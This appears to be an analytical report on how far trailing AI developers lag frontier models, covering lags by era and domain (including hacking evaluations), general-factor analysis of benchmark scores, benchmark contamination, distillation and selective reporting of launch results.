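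Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of large language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era, they chose about four benchmarks, scaled the results on each so that the best was 100, and averaged the scaled results. They argue that a frontier developer starts each era by taking the lead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI started the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 passed it 8.5 months later. Anthropic started the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. The researchers conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

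Three eras are few to base a trend on, and the result for the last one depends on which model is counted as its start. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and no open-weight model passed it for six months. Counting from GPT-5.2, the time to catch up fell by less than a third. The lags also run forward from the first model of each era, so they don't show how far behind the trailing developers still were once they had matched it.

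If private data is the obstacle, as Lambert argues, trailing developers should need longer to catch up in specialist office work than they did in coding. If the halving trend continues instead, they should need two or three months.

Both arguments make it less surprising that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from just ahead of GPT-6 Astra to well behind it when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. If no single distance exists, the old and new results could both be accurate for different mixtures of work. Someone who believes in one true distance has to ask which result was closer to it.

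### Lags by domain

Evaluators have measured hacking more carefully than most other domains. AISI tests models on 70 narrow tasks that each need a specific skill, and on simulated networks that the models have to attack from beginning to end. The network with the most published results takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, and nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best model at hacking even when it was new. Both models were therefore two or three months further behind on the longer tasks.

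AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. If the problem is long plans, the important division may be between short and long tasks rather than between hacking and other subjects, and a model with this weakness would also fall behind on long tasks in software or law.

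The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how the distance can vary even within one benchmark. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, with credit for intermediate milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but all of its points came from the easier milestones. It never reached the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 tasks. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

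A weakness like this may not last. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model with an Anthropic model from June on three new networks with stronger defenses. The two performed about equally, although neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

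There are fewer estimates for single domains outside hacking. One comes from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses 60 photos from three builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

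Barry's figure comes from a hacking-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Epoch AI describes in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch first fits the index to its usual benchmarks plus 34 hacking benchmarks. It then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the hacking results alone. The method forces every domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics. The lags are still usable because they depend only on when a closed model first reached a given score.

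| Domain | Model | Evaluator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | More than 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 months |
| All domains together | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
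| Furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

These lags vary by about three months, but part of the variation comes from method. Epoch got a lag of either four or six months from the same overall data, depending on its rule for ties. Comparisons are more useful when they keep the evaluator and the model the same, as AISI's do. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and overall capability, and found it about two months closer to the frontier in hacking. Epoch instead found a longer lag in hacking than the four months it had found overall in May, so the evaluators disagree on whether trailing developers are relatively strong or weak at hacking.

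### The case for one general factor

The main objection to this view is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. If a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding this well, a single number should summarize both reasonably well.

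Researchers usually test this with principal-component analysis, a method for finding how few numbers can reproduce a large table of scores. An invented example with six models and three tests shows how it works.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 90 | 75 | 50 | 72 |
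| F | 75 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The analyst first subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Each test now has a variance of 1, which makes 3 in total. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three results that spreads the models out as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) For this table the weights are 0.57 for mathematics, 0.59 for coding and 0.57 for hacking, so the sum is nearly a plain average. This is the first principal component. Its variance is 2.83, and its share of the total is

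2.83 / 3 = 94%

The analyst then looks for the sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first component. In this example, that second component contrasts mathematics with hacking and accounts for 5% of the variance. Researchers call the first component a general factor when it has positive weights on every test and accounts for a very large share of the variance.

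Real tables give similar results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed 77 open models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three, which they interpreted as general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks, fitting the relationship only on models weaker than GPT-3.5. The general factor can therefore help predict results on a different kind of task, as well as summarize the scores it was derived from.

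However, the first analysis used base models, which have had no post-training. A second analysis of models with some post-training, including GPT-4, gave similar results, but companies have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis in late 2025 on newer models and tests. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Of the other components, only the second stood out from those found in random data of the same shape, and only barely. This second component gave high weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

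Half is well below 80%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Epoch used a wider range of tests and had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models.

### Two models near the top

A general factor across many models can coexist with very large differences between two of them. Suppose a frontier developer released models A, B, C, D and F in the table at six-month intervals, and a trailing developer released E on the same day as F. E is 15 points ahead of F in mathematics but 35 points behind in hacking, where it has only just reached D's level. The trailing developer is therefore in the lead in mathematics and six months behind in hacking.

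This is consistent with the 94%, because the first component mostly reflects the distance between weak models like A and strong ones like F, which is far larger than any difference between subjects. In standardized units, E and F are 0.54 apart in mathematics, 0.19 in coding and 1.36 in hacking, which gives a squared distance of 2.19. On the first component they are 0.58 apart, which gives a squared distance of 0.33. The first component therefore accounts for 94% of the variance among all six models but only 15% of the squared distance between the top two.

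Epoch gives a similar warning about its own correlations. METR's tests of task length cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. When a test covers only recent models, its ranking can differ more from those of other tests. In the invented table, the correlation between mathematics and hacking scores is 0.85 across all six models but zero across D, E and F.

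Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this effect in real scores by splitting models into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The fall is only suggestive evidence that the general factor is breaking up, because the later group contained only four models. With so few, even unrelated scores would typically give a first component that explains more than half the variance.

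A better test is whether the models' ranking reverses between benchmarks. If models differed in only one ability, the gap would vary in size between benchmarks, but the same model would always come first, apart from noise. CAISI's July results show a clear reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified (about two and a half standard errors) and lost by 22 points on a set of hacking challenges (more than five standard errors). The two models were only 3 points apart on the tasks that involve turning software flaws into attacks, so their relative strengths vary even within hacking.

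GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the hacking challenges, 9 points below Opus 4.8 and 31 below GPT-5.5. Both of those are frontier models, so how far a trailing developer is behind depends on which one is used for comparison. An evaluator who measures the lag domain by domain normally compares the trailing model with the best closed model in each domain. The combination of those best results is stronger than any single model a frontier developer sells, and Opus 4.8 would trail it too. This may be one reason why Epoch's lags for single domains are longer than its overall lag.

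An overall lag is still useful for some purposes. A model's rank alone is enough to predict fairly well whether it will beat a model from two years earlier at almost any task, but not whether it will beat a close competitor at a particular task. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its own domain.

### Whether skills spread

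Benchmark scores can't show why the general factor exists, because they would look much the same under both of the possibilities Epoch describes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all the abilities and companies pay for them.

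In the deep world, a trailing developer that bought coding environments would also make its model better at law, and a single lag would fairly describe the developer's position. In the contingent world, it would have to buy legal environments as well, as Lambert expects. Epoch counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

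The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. The company wrote in *GLM-5.3* that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and that the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. If Z.ai was mainly training for coding, the gains spread to hacking. But hacking is close to coding, so this gives little reason to expect gains in accounting.

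Kimi K3.1 Pro, also produced by extra post-training, improved greatly on terminal tasks and hardly at all on research physics. The two cases suggest that skills transfer much more to similar tasks than to distant ones, but two models are a small sample, and neither company has run the experiment that would settle the question.

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, has not leaked into training data, and is unlike anything developers train for. If models' scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favor the deep world. But nobody outside the companies knows what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't say with confidence which tasks are unusual for those models.

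## Contamination and overfitting: whose scores are inflated?

Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can't easily tell how much of a benchmark score comes from preparation. Researchers have found signs of contamination in models from China, Europe and the United States. That makes everyone's scores less trustworthy, but it changes the gap between two developers only if one gained more points than the other. Few studies measure that difference. Many test only one side of the comparison, and others show that a model has seen a question but not how many points that added to its score.

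### How preparation raises a score

The most direct route is a copy of the test in the training data, which the developer may have collected from the web by accident. The model can then answer some questions from memory, but it gains points only where it would otherwise have been wrong. If the leaked questions are of average difficulty,

inflation = leaked share × chance of recall × (1 − true score)

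Suppose 30% of a test leaks to two developers and both models memorize every leaked answer. A model with a true score of 90% rises to 93%, while one with a true score of 60% rises to 72%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, even though neither model has become better at answering new questions. Equal contamination therefore tends to inflate the weaker model's score more.

Reworded and translated questions can have the same effect, because a model that has learned an answer in one wording or language can often give it in another. A model trained on enough variants may also learn how to handle that kind of question. That ability is real but can be narrow, helping with other questions from the same benchmark but hardly at all with a different test of the same subject.

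Many developers train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, without using its actual questions. *AI benchmarks are confusing. Here's why* (Dickson, 2025) mentions reports that AI companies pay experts huge sums to write training examples aimed at particular tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam. This training can build real skill, since practice on thousands of mathematics problems makes a model better at mathematics. It can also teach habits that help only on tests, such as choosing a letter in a multiple-choice exam. It is overfitting only to the extent that it raises the benchmark score more than it raises ability on similar tasks the model hasn't seen.

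A developer can also overfit by using public test scores to make decisions, even without training on anything like the test. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it releases the version with the highest score, that score will be 3.7 points too high on average. Choosing by score is more useful when the versions really differ in quality. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive tests on benchmarks. That probably improved the models as well as fitting them to those benchmarks.

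Distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can combine several of these effects. The student can learn real methods from the teacher's worked solutions, but it can also learn test answers that the teacher memorized. It learns most about the subjects its developer questioned the teacher about.

### Ways of detecting contamination

A developer can search its training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. It looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search for shared passages alone can miss reworded questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. No developer could easily check all of its web-scale training data this carefully (Alibaba trained some of its Qwen models on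 up to 36 trillion tokens). Outsiders can't check the data unless the developer publishes it.

Outsiders can instead give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly.

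| Mathematics test | Qwen, given 60% | Llama, given 60% | Qwen, given 80% | Llama, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 55.4% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen was clearly trained on many of the older test questions. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it still gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its ability to complete partial questions ends at about the point where the tests become newer than the model.

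The last two columns show how the method can produce a false positive. Llama completed 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, although Meta had released it before the exam. Contest problems often end in stock phrases, so a model can guess the last fifth of one without having seen it. Missed contamination is harder to rule out, because a model can remember an answer without remembering the wording of the question, or its developer may have trained it not to recite text.

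These results show unequal contamination between Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, but not how many points it added to Qwen's score on complete questions. Part of Qwen's advantage was probably real. When Wu and colleagues trained both models on randomly generated arithmetic, which neither could have seen before, Qwen improved beyond the best of its 16 initial attempts and Llama didn't.

The same experiments showed how later training can bring out memorized answers. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning with rewards given at random rather than for correct answers, its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. Part of the rise came from learning the expected answer format, but they attribute most of it to recall. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama, and did not reliably improve Qwen's results on the new arithmetic.

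Another method compares a model's results on questions written before and after its training data ends. One example is the comparison of AIME 2024 with AIME 2025, in which Chinese models lost more points than Western ones. The method can go wrong if the newer questions are harder or the cutoff date is wrong. *BenchChecker* (2026), a tool for auditing tests of bug-fixing, assumes that training ended three months before release for models whose developers don't publish a date. It also had few questions from after the cutoffs, because most of the bug fixes in the benchmarks it studied predate 2023 and nearly all the leading models trained on data from 2024 or later.

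### A fresh copy of an old test

Researchers can check for inflated scores without knowing any model's cutoff by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the top models scored over 95% by 2024. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without AI help. They called the new test GSM1k and kept it private.

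The researchers put most of their work into making the two tests equally hard. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. A second group of people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. They then gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test, and these people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other testers tried to spot the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

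The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new test. Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models did worse on it at almost every size. China's Yi and Google's Gemma models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models showed little or no drop.

This is evidence that some models' scores are inflated more than others', and it favors the view that trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. But the pattern didn't follow national lines, and it may have little to do with how carefully each company prepared its data. Google built both Gemini and Gemma. Mistral's largest model showed no drop, although its smaller ones did, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had protected only its largest model from contamination. They leaned toward the explanation that a strong model can solve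 such easy problems whether or not they were in its training data. On a harder test, where the leaders also make many mistakes, a leak could inflate their scores too.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which is a rough sign of whether the test was in its training data. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more points, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfit models, did not assign the text an especially high probability. It was trained on synthetic data about the steps of mathematical solutions, which may have carried information about the test without including its questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but lost hardly any points.

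The models in this study are long obsolete, so it doesn't show who inflates scores today. The method also can't detect when a developer has trained heavily on school mathematics, because that training improves a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k alike.

### Preparation for the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the kind of preparation that GSM1k can't detect. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. When trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

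The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones very little, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

Memorized questions probably weren't the main reason for the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators normally don't list the options in the prompt, and instead check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer and older models did equally well under this method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, so they had become better at multiple-choice exams without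 necessarily having more knowledge.

In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models at first looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and than Pythia, an older family whose training data contained few test-like tasks. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. This is strong evidence that unequal preparation can create a gap between developers, although it comes from small, early models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that models' rankings on two mathematics tests agreed much better after every model had practiced.

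Whether Qwen's lost lead was "fake" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Qwen really was the better choice for someone who wanted to use a base model for school mathematics without further training, but someone planning to train the model further on that task had no reason to prefer it.

### Image classifiers that kept their order

In image recognition, years of tuning against a public test did little to distort comparisons between models. Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to compare image classifiers throughout the 2010s, so many groups chose their designs partly by their ImageNet scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, but the classifiers' ranking stayed largely the same, and a model's lead on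 the old photographs tended to grow slightly on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to somewhat harder images, not to repeated tuning.

A buyer who had chosen a classifier by its ImageNet ranking would therefore have chosen well, even though every published score overstated accuracy on the new photographs. But the result may not carry over to language models. Most of the classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet images, so they differed mainly in design. AI companies each choose their own training data, and both GSM1k and the experiments on equal practice suggest that inflation is unequal because the data differ.

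### Leaked tests in Chinese base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the most direct recent comparison of developers, covers four Chinese companies. Researchers gave each company's base model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced one programming problem, including the original's misspelling of "example".

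The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the official answer, when the input contained no part of it. This is more convincing evidence of a leak than completing half a question, because the model gets no help with the wording. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
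|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Marking every leaked question wrong drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that the model could not have solved any of them by itself. ERNIE's results on GSM8K show that this is too harsh. It recited 80% of the problems, and its score falls from 91% to 17% when those count as wrong, so it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of those it didn't. ERNIE may be able to solve most GSM8K problems without having memorized them, or it may have memorized more than it recited. Testing it on new problems would help to show which is true.

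ERNIE's true average could therefore be anywhere from below 69 to nearly 85, and its rank among the four is uncertain. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, yet only 6% of its problems counted as leaked for ERNIE. The model may have memorized the original solutions instead of the ones HumanEval+ supplies.

Even so, the difference in exposure between Baidu and DeepSeek is too large to be explained by the method, which is a good reason not to treat Chinese developers as a single group. The difference doesn't show that Chinese developers inflate their scores more than American companies do, because the researchers tested no American model.

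They couldn't have run the same test on the leading closed models, because the developers don't release the base versions. The finished products are post-trained to stop after answering, which makes this kind of recitation harder to trigger. Contamination is therefore easier to detect in openly released models, and a count of published findings will tend to make their developers look worse.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and rules it never received

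Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had additional post-training, scored 67%. Some of that gain may have come from knowledge of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which K3.1 Pro stated rules from the benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did.

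One task is to write music in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It also kept following a hidden rule after the auditors edited a task to contradict that rule. A capable model might guess some rules like the vocal ranges, since choral voices have conventional ones, but it's hard to explain the second result as a guess from the instructions.

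*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for Kimi K3. When the paper started K3.1 Pro's reasoning for it and had it list its instructions, the model stated such a rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. An AI judge made these counts, so they probably contain some errors.

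If K3.1 Pro would have failed all nine tasks in the first experiment without knowing the rules, its 67% score would fall to roughly 53%, still far above Kimi K3's 13%. The same assumption would remove about 52 points in the second experiment, nearly the whole gain. This assumption is extreme, because a model can know a rule and also be able to do the task. Real skill probably accounts for much of the improvement, especially since K3.1 Pro also gained 15 points on AutomationBench-AA's private tasks, but the size of the inflation is very uncertain.

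The same researchers also tested for overfitting with MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. K3.1 Pro fell from 84% on the originals to 68% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 76% to 63%. The changed tasks may be harder for everyone, and there are no human results to rule that out, as there were for GSM1k. With so few tasks, the difference between the two models' drops could easily be chance. Neither experiment included an American model, so we can't tell from them whether Moonshot's scores are more inflated than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

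### Contamination at the frontier

American frontier models have seen test questions too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the software test and urged other developers to do the same. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks over up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some official fixes or task descriptions. Claude quoted a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini gave the details of another after receiving only the task's ID.

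OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently, and judged that 59% had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that they didn't request. A model that has seen the official fix has a large advantage on such tasks, because good programming alone may not be enough to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

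Contamination can help the leaders most on tasks like these. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. In CAISI's evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 90%, so both must have passed some faulty tasks, either by recall or by guessing what the tests required. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, which it could have reached without passing any of them. If the Claude models passed them by recall, their lead over DeepSeek on this benchmark is inflated.

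That is only a possibility, since V4 may have recalled fixes too. OpenAI tested no trailing developer and gave no contamination rates by model, so its audit shows that scores are inflated but not that some developers' scores are inflated more than others'. OpenAI had a competitive interest in which coding test the industry used, but the examples it published are specific enough to be convincing. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

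*BenchChecker* also examined closed models, using code published after each model's training to estimate how often the model would seem to recognize code it had never seen. Against that baseline, every closed model in the study had probably trained on the software projects behind two bug-fixing benchmarks. Removing the tasks most likely to be contaminated significantly lowered the closed models' scores. But the remaining tasks might also have been harder, and the result doesn't establish whether contamination raised closed models' scores more than those of open-weight models.

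Smaller models from leading American companies can be contaminated too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which collects earlier contamination checks, lists Google's Gemma 2 9B as contaminated on all seven multilingual benchmarks in one comparison.

Some frontier developers have also had access to tests that their rivals lacked. OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and even without training on those problems, it could use them to choose which kinds of mathematics to train its models on. Anthropic and Google don't have that access, so any benefit would distort the gaps among the leaders as well as the gap to trailing developers. If OpenAI's lead were larger on the problems it can see than on the rest, that would suggest the access had helped.

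OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also received ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles, without the answers, over successive rounds of testing. A company that kept the puzzles could have people solve many of them to produce an answer key, though nothing public suggests that any company has done so. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own machines, so DeepSeek didn't receive the puzzles through that test. If exposure made any difference, it inflated GPT-5.5's score and explains part of its 33-point lead over V4 on ARC-AGI-2.

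### Distillation and narrow gains

In 2023, developers of open models hoped to catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that these imitations copied ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but improved much less at factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People hired to compare the answers had trouble noticing the difference. Training on ChatGPT's answers therefore made the gap look smaller in human ratings than it was in ability.

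Distillation has become more powerful since then. Developers can now train on long worked solutions and records of agents completing tasks, which contain much more of the method than a chat answer does. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at competition mathematics after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Chinese developers also have far better base models now, and Gudibande and colleagues had blamed much of the remaining gap on the weakness of the open base models they studied.

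Anthropic accused Chinese developers in 2026 of distilling its Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, specifically accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. The accusation is unproven, but The Decoder suggests it would explain why K3 did so well on general benchmarks and so badly at hacking. In the joint British and American test, K3 scored 32% at turning software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little hacking.

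The explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without distillation. Moonshot may have had fewer training environments for hacking, or may have chosen to work on coding first. By December, AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. If filtered outputs held K3 back, Moonshot must have found another source of hacking skill within a few months. The distillation explanation would be more convincing if K3 were also unusually weak in other subjects that Anthropic's filters block.

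Even if Moonshot did distill Claude, K3's coding scores aren't necessarily inflated, because a model can learn to program from another model's solutions. The scores would be misleading if people assumed that K3 was equally close to the frontier in subjects the distillation didn't cover. People may also overestimate how well Moonshot would do without a stronger model to copy.

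## Selective reporting and missing models

A comparison can mislead even when every score is accurate and no test questions have leaked. Developers publish their own launch tables and choose which benchmarks and rivals to include, what settings to use, how many attempts to make and which version of the model to enter.

### Reporting the best five of twenty

Suppose two equally capable models take the same 20 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. One developer then publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model had its largest leads. On average, those leads will be 7.5, 5.6, 4.5, 3.7 and 3.0 points, so its table will show an average lead of about 4.9 points.

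| Best results published, out of 20 | Average lead shown |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 points |
| 15 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points |
| 1 | 7.5 points |

A reader who treated the five results as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The lead would then be 2.7 standard errors, which looks convincing. But the rival could show an equally large lead by publishing its own best five. Even a model that was really 3 points worse on average would appear nearly 2 points ahead.

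Models also differ in their strengths, so not all of the variation is chance. If a developer publishes only web-design tests because its model is good at web design, the lead it reports is real, and the table misleads only readers who take it as a measure of overall ability. Kimi K3's launch list, which has many vision tests and no hacking tests, may be an example of this.

A model's apparent lead also depends on which rivals it is compared with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that people who promote a model typically pick its competitors and often rescore them themselves. They may spend weeks finding good prompts for their own model but run the rival once with default settings. Publishing only the best of five runs also adds 2.3 points on average if a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points.

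### What developers publish at launch

Developers report few of the same benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between October 2025 and October 2026, which together reported 26 public coding benchmarks. Only three of these (Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE) appeared in releases from all six developers, while 14 appeared in releases from just one. Even SWE-bench Pro appeared in only 20 of the 39 releases. Some of these differences have an innocent explanation, because benchmarks came and went during the year, but they leave few results that readers can compare directly.

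The overlap is even smaller across all subjects. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Because some benchmarks are popular, two models share more than the one or two they would if developers chose benchmarks at random. Artificial Analysis, which runs a common set of benchmarks itself, had scores for 64.2% of the combinations in its own table.

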